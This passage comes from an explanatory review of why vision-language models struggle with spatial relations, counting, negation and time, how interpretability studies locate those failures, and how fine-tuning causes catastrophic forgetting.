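Captions in other languages might also mention things that English captions leave out. Earlier work had shown that people from different cultures describe different aspects of the same image, and that adding translated captions improves CLIP's image classification. Kamath and colleagues tested an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 whose training data included non-English captions translated into English. It scored lower than the English-only model of the same size on spatial questions (27.4% versus 30.6%) and temporal questions (51.5% versus 58.5%). Its negation score was higher (15.5% versus 11.5%) but still far below chance.

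The researchers conclude that speakers of all languages omit this information. Grice's maxims would lead us to expect this, since he didn't intend them only for English. But the counting score fell from 43.4% to 23.3%, and it shouldn't have nearly halved if the captions omitted counts only as often as English ones do. The two models probably differ in other ways too, and comparing two small models can't support a claim about all languages.

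### Asking for what people leave out

If captions lack spatial language because nobody asked for it, asking for it should make it more common. Differences between existing datasets suggest that instructions can have this kind of effect. COCO's annotators were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, and temporal language is even rarer in COCO than in LAION. The instructions used to create the LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo data requested object counts and positions, and both are more common there than in LAION. However, these datasets contain different pictures, so the instructions may not be the only cause.

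Kamath and colleagues removed this difference by having online workers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three of the sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the dataset collected for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four kinds of information. They then counted the captions that contained each kind.

| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | All four requested |
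|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Before/after | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

People can evidently describe what a picture lacks and what came before it, but they hardly ever do so unless asked. Asking for one kind of information does little to elicit the others. The LLaVA-1.5 instructions roughly doubled the number of spatial captions but produced no temporal ones. With only 100 captions per set, the difference between 14 spatial captions under the new instructions and 8 in COCO could easily be chance, but the increases in negation and temporal language are far too large for that.

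Longer captions do not remove the need for better instructions. When the workers had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, 10 of 50 captions contained spatial language and 25 contained counts, about twice the rate in the short captions. None contained a negation or a temporal relation.

The researchers still had to show that a model learns from captions written under the new instructions. They could not afford a training set of such captions, so they imitated one for counting. They mixed 9,000 counting questions from the TallyQA dataset with 17,138 of LLaVA's instruction-tuning examples. Counting then made up 39% of the mixture, the same share that their instructions had produced. They trained LLaVA-1.5 13B on this mixture for one pass. They trained a control model on the same number of examples from LLaVA's data alone, about 7% of which involve counting.

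The score on the counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4% with the mixture and to 50.7% in the control. The additional questions therefore added 3.7 points, or about 19 of the 507 images, which is a small effect for a single training run. The untrained model scores 48.9% in the main results and 49.8% here, a difference as large as the control's gain. It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from more information about number or from practice at the task, because TallyQA, like the test, consists of counting questions. The experiment supports the claim that targeted data helps a little with counting. The study did not include fine-tuning on additional spatial captions.

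### Is a high score a broad skill?

Some models can overcome the gap. Qwen2-VL, an earlier relative of Qwen2.5-VL, scores 98.3% on the spatial test with 7 billion parameters, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scores 98.5%, so the design of these models doesn't prevent them from telling left from right. Their developers haven't published enough about the training data for outsiders to say what made the difference, but Kamath and colleagues suspect it was careful data collection.

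Qwen2-VL may have scored 98.3% because it understands spatial relations in general, or because its training covered questions like these, with two everyday objects, a plain background and four possible relations. Harder tests can help show which explanation is right.

*OmniSpatial* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) tests spatial skills that simple left-right questions leave out. Human annotators wrote its 1,500 test questions, on subjects including traffic, moving objects, folding and rotating shapes, and views from other positions. Humans score 92.6% on average, while the best models of mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, score just over 56%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the successor to the model that nearly solved What'sUp, scores 39.2%. GPT-4 Turbo scores 34.1% without the images, so seeing them helps Qwen surprisingly little.

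The viewpoint questions most resemble the example of the cup and the plate. Qwen2.5-VL 7B answers 64.5% correctly from the camera's position, but only 33.2% from the position of another person or object in the scene and 37.4% from an imagined position. Human accuracy falls much less, from 98.5% to 94.3% and 90.3% respectively. People avoid the word "left" in captions because it is unclear whose left is meant, and this ambiguity may also explain why captions teach so little about changing viewpoint.

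A training experiment in the same paper distinguishes between the two readings of a high score more directly. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 200,000 questions generated from templates, and its average on OmniSpatial rose by only 1.3 points, from 40.3% to 41.6%. But its score on questions from the camera's viewpoint rose from 59.4% to 72.6%. The model improved at the kind of question that templates produce, but little at other kinds. Fine-tuning on 6,900 more varied examples raised the average by 7.8 points. Some of this advantage must come from the examples' similarity to the test, since the researchers collected both in mostly the same way. Adding these examples to another training set also raised the score on a separate benchmark, VSI-Bench, by two points.

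Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven gains in *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence*. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on spatial questions from three sources, two of which also supply tests. The model gained 26 points on one of those tests, MindCube-Tiny, and 19 on the other, SPAR-Bench. It gained 3 points on ViewSpatial, a test of locating things from different viewpoints, and half a point on spatial questions from BLINK. Ordinary fine-tuning on spatial data therefore helps most with questions that resemble the data.

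*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) uses images of points instead of objects. Each image contains a set of blue points and a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of it in red. The model has to state, for instance, which way the red points must move to match the blue ones. Four open models average between 47% and 52%, close to chance. One of them, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, scores 93.6% on a version of What'sUp but answers "counterclockwise" to all 200 rotation questions.

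Qwen2.5-VL 7B can handle simple shifts, and its 32-billion-parameter version gets 91.5% of shifts along a line right and about 82% of shifts in a plane. The average score obscures this important exception to Gazak and colleagues' conclusion that the open models have no spatial competence on this test. Accuracy on rotation stays at chance, at 48.2% for the larger model. The ability to tell left from right thus seems to carry over from cups and plates to bare points, which is more than coverage of one format would allow, but it doesn't extend to other spatial operations. After fine-tuning on points in an ordinary square grid, the models showed no improvement on the same kind of question in polar coordinates, where a point's position is an angle and a distance. The model's internal vectors may still contain more spatial information than its answers reveal.

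### Frontier models in 2026

Frontier models now score much higher. On the point sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. Gazak and colleagues report scores of 84–94% for thirty untrained people, although scores were as low as 71% on some types of question.

*Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison with humans. It tests six frontier models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max, at the strongest reasoning setting suitable for each task, and takes its human figures from the benchmarks it uses.

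| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning in 2D | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in 3D and across views | 89.6 | 66.8–77.2 | 94.1 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |

On flat spatial questions, the best model has caught up with people. The other five haven't, and all of them are at least 16 points behind once a question involves depth or several views. Counting was the contrastive models' strongest of the three skills but is now GPT-6 Astra's weakest. Rasheed and colleagues included OmniSpatial but combined benchmarks into one score per capability, so their results don't show how far the gap of more than 30 points on OmniSpatial has closed.

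GPT-6 Astra looks weaker in other tests. Fu and colleagues measured 57.0% for it on ViewSpatial and 56.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Reasoning effort may explain part of the contrast, since higher effort improved GPT-6 Astra's 2D spatial scores in the tests by Rasheed and colleagues. Those tests also didn't include ViewSpatial.

ViewSpatial is weak evidence that frontier models still struggle to take another viewpoint. All six general models in the comparison score between 54.8% and 57.9% on it, although their scores on MindCube-Tiny range from 67.9% to 90.6%. The narrow range could reflect a weakness that all the models share, or ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers. A human score would help to distinguish these explanations, but the results table doesn't include one. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 also do better on ViewSpatial from a person's viewpoint than from the camera's, the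 opposite of the pattern on OmniSpatial.

There is firmer evidence that models recover the arrangement of a scene better than its measurements. *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026) found this in all 54 combinations of model and scene type. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 59.5, but reached its goal in only 30.3% of the navigation tasks. Knowing that a cup is to the left of a plate is enough to answer a question about their relative positions, but a robot that has to pick up the cup also needs to know how far away it is.

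Models still struggled to manipulate shapes mentally at the end of 2025. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a spatial visualisation task where humans score about 79%. Results like this can become outdated within months. On BrickVision, a benchmark from *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?* (Yan, Xue and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scores 18.9% and GPT-6 Astra 68.7%. Models must keep track of unlabelled objects that are hard to tell apart in words, and answer by pointing. Caption writers probably say little about such objects too, but for a different reason from Grice's. Even a writer who wanted to single one out would struggle to find the words.

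Whether the failures with negation and time persist is less certain, because the newest models that Kamath and colleagues tested date from 2024. One of them, o1, already scored 97.0% on the before-and-after test, so that failure had largely disappeared in at least one model. On negation, o1 scored 64.7%, the highest in the study but far below the human score of 100%. GPT-4o, an earlier model from the same company, had scored 22.2%. Because scores changed that much between two models from one developer, the 2024 results are a poor guide to how a 2026 model handles the word "not".

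## What happens inside the model when it is asked about position

A wrong answer about left and right could come from a fault in any of several parts of the model. The vision encoder may have dropped the objects' positions, the adapter may have blurred them, or the language model may have received them but not used them. The right fix depends on which part failed, because training the language model on spatial questions can't recover positions that the encoder never passed on. Researchers have tried to locate the fault by reading and altering the model's internal vectors while it processes a question.

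### From patches to an answer

When the encoder processes the photograph of the cup and the plate, it gives each patch a signal for its position. Without that signal, it would treat the patches as an unordered collection. The patches exchange information in the encoder's layers, so the vector for a patch of bare tabletop may also carry information about the cup. Information about position can fade at this step if the encoder's training never rewarded keeping it, and training to match images with captions rarely does.

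If the photograph has 560 by 560 pixels, as in the earlier example, the adapter pools its patches into 20 rows of 20 blocks, whose vectors enter the language model row by row. One block to the right is one place later in the sequence, and one block down is 20 places later. Pooling may blur distances below 28 pixels, but the cup and the plate are much further apart than that. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that the image vectors can also have such large magnitudes that their content overwhelms the positional signal when the language model compares tokens. In controlled experiments, normalising these magnitudes improved spatial answers without harming object recognition.

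Each layer of the language model then updates every token's vector with information from other tokens. The share that token *n* takes from token *j* is the attention weight

*a*<sub>n,j</sub> = exp(*s*<sub>n,j</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> exp(*s*<sub>n,k</sub>)

where the score *s*<sub>n,j</sub> measures how relevant *j* is to *n* according to the trained weights. Each layer runs several such calculations in parallel, called attention heads. In most VLMs the image comes before the question, and tokens attend only to themselves and to earlier tokens. The image vectors therefore can't change in response to the question. The words "cup" and "plate" can take in information from the image, and the final token of the prompt can take it from those words, from the image, or from both.

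The model predicts the answer from the final token's vector. Even if that vector still contains the position information, the prediction may follow the language prior, which is what the language model expects to be true before it takes the image into account.

### Where the model attends

In *Why Is Spatial Reasoning Hard for VLMs?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured attention in LLaVA models. Image tokens make up about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's input but receive only about 10% of the attention. The researchers concluded that the location of the attention matters more than the amount. The models tended to answer correctly when their attention overlapped the objects in question, and this link appeared in the intermediate layers.

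The attention patterns also differed between familiar relations, such as "on the left side of", and unfamiliar ones, such as "in front of". LLaVA-1.5 was more confident and more accurate when the correct answer was "left" or "right" than when it was another relation. Kamath and colleagues, however, found that models do better with "on" and "under". The results may differ because the prompts were different, or LLaVA may favour the words "left" and "right" under Chen and colleagues' prompt, which would raise its accuracy on images where one of those words is the correct answer.

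Cluttered pictures seem to make attention less focused. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (2025) reports that in Qwen2.5-VL 3B, attention narrows to the relevant region in the deeper layers when the scene is simple, but stays spread out when the scene is full of colours and textures. The images came from TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs, so this is only indirect evidence about spatial questions.

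### Sharpening and smoothing attention

Chen and colleagues used their observation to design fixes that need no training. The first, ScalingVis, multiplies the final token's scores for all image tokens by a constant *α*, in every head and layer. If two patches have scores of 2 and 1, the first normally gets *e*, or about 2.7, times as much attention as the second. Setting *α* to 2 raises the ratio to 7.4, which concentrates attention, and setting it to 0.5 lowers the ratio to 1.6, which spreads attention more evenly. For each test, the researchers chose *α* from five values between 0.5 and 2 using a small validation set.

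Sharpening always worked best on ordinary photographs from COCO and Visual Genome, but smoothing usually worked better on the staged pictures of the What'sUp benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that because LLaVA trained on COCO images, its attention on them is roughly right and only needs to be more precise, while on unfamiliar pictures it is often wrong and needs to spread to other regions. For each question, their second method, AdaptVis, sharpens attention if the probability the model gives its own answer is above a threshold and smooths it if the probability is below.

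The table gives accuracy in per cent. Controlled A covers the relations "left", "right", "on" and "under", and Controlled B covers "left", "right", "in front" and "behind". "One" and "two" refer to the number of objects in the question.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5 | With ScalingVis | With AdaptVis | LLaVA-1.6 | With ScalingVis | With AdaptVis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled A | 60.3 | 64.5 | 84.9 | 48.2 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
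| Controlled B | 73.1 | 75.2 | 83.8 | 63.0 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| COCO, one | 53.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 59.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 |
| COCO, two | 58.2 | 59.4 | 59.9 | 41.8 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Visual Genome, one | 35.9 | 42.7 | 42.7 | 31.6 | 38.2 | 35.2 |
| Visual Genome, two | 40.8 | 48.1 | 48.1 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 17.2 |

The much-quoted gain of 50 points is for LLaVA-1.6 on Controlled A. No gain on the everyday photographs exceeds 10 points, and LLaVA-1.5 gains less than 2 on COCO. Controlled A also has a stricter score, which counts a pair of objects only if the model gets all four of their arrangements right. Both models start at 0.0% on it. LLaVA-1.6's initial ordinary accuracy of 48.2% is about what a model would get if it were right on two of the four relations and wrong on the other two, and correcting such an imbalance can produce a very large gain. With AdaptVis, the strict score rises to 57.0%.

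Why the method works is less clear. The weights must add up to one across all tokens, so multiplying the image scores also changes the total attention the image gets. If the two patches above share the final token's attention with one text token that has a score of 2, doubling the image scores raises the image's share from 58% to 89%. The gains therefore can't be attributed only to better placement of attention within the image.

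The method also depends on knowing the test in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best *α* and threshold vary with the images and prompts, and that they need a validation set to find them. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask has no such set. This is a serious limitation for inputs unlike the training data, where the gains are largest.

### Reading answers directly from the encoder

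Adjusting attention could not recover the positions if the encoder had lost them. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) tested what the encoder retains by examining its output without the language model. They used four vision encoders, including CLIP, and four VLMs, each of which combined one of the encoders with the language model Vicuna and was trained on LLaVA-1.5's data. The encoders stayed frozen, so each VLM received the same vectors that the researchers examined.

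Most of their tasks depend on where things are, though none involves left and right. In the matching tasks, the model must say which of four points in a second image, labelled A to D, corresponds to a marked point in the first. To get an answer from the encoder alone, the researchers compared the vector at the marked point with those at the four candidates and chose the most similar. They gave the VLM the same images with a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a blank image. These are the results for CLIP, in per cent.

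| Task | Encoder alone | Full VLM | VLM with a blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two objects is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Same point, new viewpoint or lighting | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Same part of a similar object | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Part with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
| Same artistic style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

On most of these tasks, the full VLM does about as well without the picture as with it. It also chooses each answer letter about as often either way, so its answers seem to come largely from the language prior. Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose developers trained the encoder together with the rest of the model, show the same drop in performance from encoder to VLM.

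The researchers applied their readouts to the image vectors at successive points in the adapter and the language model. On the four tasks they tracked, the information generally remained until the last layers, so the adapter had not destroyed it. They also tried to improve the prompt by training up to ten extra vectors to put before it, using 1,000 examples of each task, but accuracy barely changed. On most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the adapter. It also reduced the bias towards certain letters. On the task with new viewpoints or lighting, it reduced the total variation distance between the letter frequencies of the model's choices and those of the correct answers from 0.494 to 0.121 (0 means the frequencies are identical, and 1 means the two have no letters in common). Fine-tuning the adapter reduced the distance only to 0.364,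 and fine-tuning the encoder left it almost unchanged at 0.500.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the VLM. For the depth task, the researchers trained a separate network on the encoder's vectors, with correct depths as examples, but they did not train the VLM for the task. For the matching tasks, they chose the comparison that solves the problem, while the VLM had to infer from the prompt that it should compare points across two images. LLaVA-1.5's instruction examples contain one image each, so this task was new to it. The experiment shows that the information is present and fairly easy to extract, but a language model may still need training to extract it. On this reading, the result fits Shu and colleagues' idea of task discrepancy well.

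### Which route the answer takes

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, used causal patching to find out how a model uses positions when it answers correctly. Causal patching moves internal vectors from one run of the model into another. The model first processes the photograph with the cup on the left and the question "Where is the cup in relation to the plate?" It then processes the mirrored photograph with the same question, and the researchers save its internal vectors. In a third run, they return to the first photograph but replace the vectors of some tokens at a chosen layer with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "left" to "right", the model was using position information from those tokens.

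The restoration score measures the size of the change:

*R* = [*P*<sub>patched</sub>(right) − *P*<sub>original</sub>(right)] / [*P*<sub>mirrored</sub>(right) − *P*<sub>original</sub>(right)]

If "right" has a probability of 0.02 for the original photograph, 0.97 for the mirrored one and 0.78 after patching, *R* is 0.8. A score of 0 means the replaced vectors made no difference, and 1 means they fully determined the answer.

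Salazar and colleagues compared two routes by which visual information can reach the final token. The direct route goes straight from the image tokens, while the text-mediated route passes through the words of the question first. To see which route Qwen3-VL 4B uses, the researchers replaced the text tokens in every layer so that text and image carried opposite answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the text.

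| Task | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0 | 91.4 |
| Location of one object in the image | 0.0 | 89.9 |

Information about relations therefore reaches the answer mostly through the question's text tokens. Patching one layer at a time shows the transfer from image to text. In early layers only the image tokens affect the answer, and from the intermediate layers onwards the text tokens do. InternVL3.5 4B and LLaVA-1.5 7B broadly share this pattern, although LLaVA also uses the text tokens to locate a single shape. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, between 79.5% and 100% of answers about relations follow the text tokens.

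Changing the question format can change the route, but only for naming objects. If the prompt lists the possible answers, the identity of the object also passes through the text, but with an open question it stays on the direct route. Relations stay on the text-mediated route in both formats. Paraphrases made little difference to any task. With "State the position of the cup relative to the plate" and two other rewordings, at least 86.5% of answers about relations still followed the text. Accuracy may be less stable, because a model can use the same route and still get a different answer.

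Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) found in *What's in the Image?* that the tokens of a request store general information about the picture. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced information about position to particular words. They swapped vectors between mirrored images and found that the words naming the objects affect the answer only in a narrow band of middle layers. The image patches affect the answer in earlier layers, and the text as a whole affects it in later layers.

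Kang and colleagues then isolated what the object's name receives. They placed an object in each cell of a four-by-four grid, recorded the vector of its name, and subtracted the average over all cells:

*Δ*(*i*, *j*) = average over objects of [*φ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) − *φ̄*(*o*)]

Here *φ*(*o*, *i*, *j*) is the vector of the word for object *o* when the object is in cell (*i*, *j*), and *φ̄*(*o*) is the word's average vector. Subtracting the average leaves a "spatial ID", a direction that stands for a place and is much the same for every object. The spatial IDs form a rough grid like the original one when plotted along their horizontal and vertical directions. Adding the ID for the opposite side to an object's name reversed the answer in just under two thirds of cases (the median of 11 models), while random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%. The added vectors were about five times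 as long as the vectors they altered. The test is therefore stronger evidence that the models can read positions from the words than that they normally rely on vectors of exactly this kind.

Models may rely on only a few attention heads to answer questions about position. *Attention in Space* (2026) found that heads specialised in spatial tasks are scarce in several model families, and that switching them off lowers accuracy while strengthening them raises it. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) likewise traces the ability to draw a box around an object to a very small set of heads. These heads are concentrated in the early to middle layers of LLaVA and the middle to late layers of InternVL, so a fix aimed at particular layers may not transfer between models.

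In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) give the encoder a larger role. They find that the language model represents spatial relations at the objects' image tokens, but this has only a secondary effect on the answer. The main signal comes from the encoder and is spread over all image tokens, including those of the background. Salazar and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the questions do. Cui and colleagues ask, for instance, what colour the square to the left of the green square is, so the answer names a property of an object instead of a relation. The two accounts are also compatible because the text can only pass on positions that the encoder supplied.

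### What the repairs can reveal

Salazar and colleagues also blocked each route in turn. Blocking attention from the final token to the image lowered Qwen3-VL 4B's accuracy on relations in photographs by only 1.5 points, while blocking attention from the question's words to the image lowered it by 34.9 points. LLaVA-1.5 7B behaves similarly on the What'sUp pictures with "in front" and "behind", losing 2.7 points when the final token is blocked and 42.4 when the question's words are. Low attention from the final token to the image is therefore not a fault in itself.

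This makes Chen and colleagues' gains puzzling, because their method adjusts a connection that LLaVA doesn't need. The adjustment may open a route that the model normally makes little use of. Salazar and colleagues found similar flexibility in Qwen3-VL, which names objects by the direct route but loses no accuracy when that route is blocked, because the text tokens hold the same information. A method can therefore improve accuracy without correcting the original fault. For relations, Salazar and colleagues suggest strengthening the link from the image to the question's words, but they haven't tested this.

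For causal patching, the researchers kept only pairs of images for which the model answered both correctly, since otherwise there is no correct answer to transfer. The results therefore only describe how the model reaches correct answers. When Qwen3-VL answers incorrectly about a photograph, the position may be missing from the image tokens, or it may fail to reach the words, and these experiments can't show which.

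### Missing from the encoder or unused by the language model?

The argument that the encoder is at fault relies mainly on contrastive models. CLIP scores near chance at choosing between captions that differ only in a spatial word, and Kang and colleagues argued in earlier work that the geometry of a shared image-text space prevents such models from representing spatial relations. But CLIP's score depends on one vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch, and these can contain positions that the single vector lacks. Takishita, Gala and colleagues, in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, found that the image vectors in three CLIP-based VLMs contain semantic information the language model can readily use, despite CLIP's known weaknesses.

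For LLaVA and simple relations, the evidence suggests that the failure is in the language model. AdaptVis changes neither the encoder nor the adapter, so it can't add information about the picture. LLaVA-1.6 gets 98.2% on Controlled A with adjusted attention, so its image vectors must already have contained the positions. LLaVA-1.5 also did better on Kamath and colleagues' spatial test with a larger language model, which is consistent with this explanation.

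In Salazar and colleagues' shape tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B names a single shape correctly every time and gets its place in the image right 75.8% of the time. When a second shape is added in the centre and the model is asked where the first one is relative to it, accuracy drops to 28.5%, barely above chance. The answer is the same in both tests, because a shape at the left of the image is also to the left of the centre. Salazar and colleagues don't discuss this comparison, but the model evidently has access to the position and fails to turn it into a relation. Qwen3-VL 4B and InternVL3.5 4B score 100% on both tests, so the fault is not inherent in this kind of design.

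*Seeing but Not Believing* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider range of models. It improved accuracy in LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL models, without any training, by masking the image to highlight the regions that the deeper layers already attend to. In models of various sizes, Cui and colleagues corrected errors on COCO photographs by amplifying the encoder's spatial signal across all image tokens. Their result suggests that the signal is present but too weak for the language model to use reliably. Whether to call this a fault of the encoder or of the language model is partly a matter of taste.

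The encoder does limit performance on finer tasks. In Fu and colleagues' tests, DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text, matched points across viewpoints and lighting with 81.9% accuracy when its output was read directly, compared with 53.2% for CLIP. Even a language model that used CLIP's vectors perfectly might therefore do poorly on this task. However, the VLM built on DINOv2 scored only 17.0%, so a better encoder alone would not have solved the problem. Kang and colleagues found wrong spatial IDs behind some errors of LLaVA and Meta's Llama models, which they attribute to either a weak encoder or poor integration of image and text, so the cause of those errors is unresolved.

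Depth may be harder for the models to judge than left and right. The spatial IDs form a flat grid, and Kang and colleagues propose that the language model has to infer distance from positions in it. When they moved an object's ID sideways, away from another object, the models became more likely to call the two "far" apart. A cup directly behind a plate occupies almost the same place in the grid as a cup in front of it, so a model that relied on the grid alone would have little information to distinguish the two arrangements.

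All these methods require access to a model's internal vectors, which outsiders don't have for systems such as GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's remaining errors on questions about depth and viewpoint could arise at any of these steps, and behavioural tests alone can't show which.

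## How fine-tuning on one task harms others

Developers often adapt a finished VLM to one job by fine-tuning it on examples. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like visual instruction tuning, raises the probability of reference answers. The model usually gets better at the job but often gets worse at other tasks, including some it used to do well. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

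### How one answer format takes over

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, and the SFT objective doesn't penalize getting worse at those tasks. The model shifts towards whatever the new examples have in common, such as a type of image, a form of answer or a small vocabulary.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that developers fine-tune a model on photographs of kitchen tables and always ask, "Which object is on the left?" Every reference answer is one word, such as "cup", so training raises the probability of stopping after one word. The model can also ignore the question and still answer correctly, since the question never changes. A user then asks, "How can you tell that the cup is on the left?", and the model outputs only "cup". If tuning has raised the probability of stopping after one word from 5% to 99% for prompts of every kind, the user will get an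 explanation about once in a hundred attempts, even if the model could still write a good one.

Fine-tuning has created a task discrepancy. The model could handle a request for an explanation before, but such a request is unlike anything in its latest training. Shu and colleagues list this problem separately, as a "pretrain-finetuning knowledge gap", and suggest that forgetting one fact can disrupt many others because the model's internal vectors link them. In the example, though, the model still has its facts about cups and has only stopped producing the kind of answer that would express them, which should be much easier to repair.

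### LLaVA after training on digits

An early experiment produced errors much like the one-word answer. *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhai, Tong and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned LLaVA on four image classification datasets, one at a time. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, and miniImagenet has 100 categories from the larger ImageNet. Every training answer took the form "The object is a(n) airplane." At test time, the prompt listed the possible categories and asked the model to choose one, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the answer matched the correct label.

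The researchers trained either the adapter alone or both the adapter and the language model, keeping the encoder frozen. They trained the language model with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA before tuning and after three passes through MNIST or CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImagenet |
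|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.0 | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 |
| Adapter, on MNIST | 98.0 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| Adapter and language model, on MNIST | 99.7 | 7.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Adapter, on CIFAR-10 | 17.1 | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 |
| Adapter and language model, on CIFAR-10 | 2.8 | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 |

A model tuned on MNIST answered "The airplane is 8" when shown a photograph of an airplane. It had evidently recognised the airplane but still ended the sentence with a digit. Models tuned on CIFAR-10 kept to that dataset's ten labels. When shown French bulldogs from miniImagenet, one answered "dog" 95% of the time, and it called most aircraft carriers ships.

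### Lost knowledge or a lost answer format?

Zhai and colleagues also scored each answer by choosing the category whose CLIP text vector was closest to the answer's. This method counts "The airplane is 8" as "airplane", whereas GPT-3.5 would reject it. By this measure, the model with an MNIST-tuned adapter scores 80.9% on CIFAR-10, up from 9.3% and above the untuned model's 68.1%. When the language model is tuned as well, the score is 62.0%. Most of the apparent forgetting after training on digits was therefore a change in how the model answered.

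A model tuned on digits probably hasn't become better at recognising animals and vehicles, so the 80.9% shouldn't be taken at face value either. Its short answers may be easier to match to a label than the untuned model's longer ones. The scoring method also affects the paper's more hopeful finding, that a little tuning helps on other datasets. After one pass through CIFAR-10 with only the adapter trained, accuracy on miniImagenet rises from 14.1% to 34.9% when GPT-3.5 judges the answers, but falls from 28.4% to 27.1% when they are scored by the distance between text vectors. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain to better alignment between image and text, but it could also come from learning to give a single label.

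Answer format can't explain every drop in accuracy. Fine-tuning CLIP's own vision encoder on MNIST for five passes reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.4% to 11.8%. CLIP doesn't write sentences, so this drop reflects a change in its image vectors. Fine-tuning on the more varied CIFAR-100 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 91.6%.

Later evidence from newer models also suggests that much of the loss is reversible. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (2025), researchers taught LLaVA-OneVision, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL five skills one after another and tracked eight other benchmarks. Tuning the whole language model improved the new skills by 31.8 points and lowered the other scores by 23.3. Some of the lost performance returned when the model went on to learn a different skill, which would be surprising if the first round of tuning had erased the knowledge. The loss also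 varied with how far the model's choice of output tokens had shifted. Updating only selected layers avoided most of the loss, so learning a new skill doesn't have to do this much damage.

### Why VLMs name objects worse than their own encoders

Zhai and colleagues also used the term "catastrophic forgetting" for a deficit that LLaVA had before they fine-tuned it. CLIP classified 95.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but LLaVA, which uses CLIP's encoder, classified only 56.7% correctly. Most of the other VLMs they tested also did worse than their encoders. "Forgetting" is a doubtful description of LLaVA's deficit, because LLaVA's developers never changed the encoder's weights, and its language model had never learned to name objects from image vectors.

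In *Why are Visually-Grounded Language Models Bad at Image Classification?*, Zhang, Unell and colleagues (2024) compared ten VLMs with two contrastive models on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. The best VLM, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 60.6% when the prompt listed the categories, while the better contrastive model scored 79.2%. LLaVA-1.5 7B can't take in a list that long and scored 22.8% without one, while the contrastive model its encoder comes from scored 74.8%. The missing list explains part of this gap, but LLaVA was still 46 points behind when both models chose among the same 100 categories, and 6 points behind when they chose between two.

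Rewording the prompt changed LLaVA's ImageNet score by about 3 points at most. Choosing the label with the highest probability, instead of letting the model write freely, raised accuracy to 35.3%. Zhang and colleagues then corrected for the language prior by ranking each label with

*t* · *p*(label | image, prompt) + (1 − *t*) · *p*(label | prompt)

where *t* is a constant. If *t* is above 1, the second term subtracts from the score of any label that the model would favour without seeing the image. This raised accuracy to 47.6%, still far below the encoder's.

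The model had retained most of the information about the category. A linear classifier trained on vectors from LLaVA's last layer reached 77.1% on ImageNet, compared with 85.2% for one trained on CLIP's output. Fu and colleagues found a similar gap between the information inside a model and its answers in their tests of depth and matching points.

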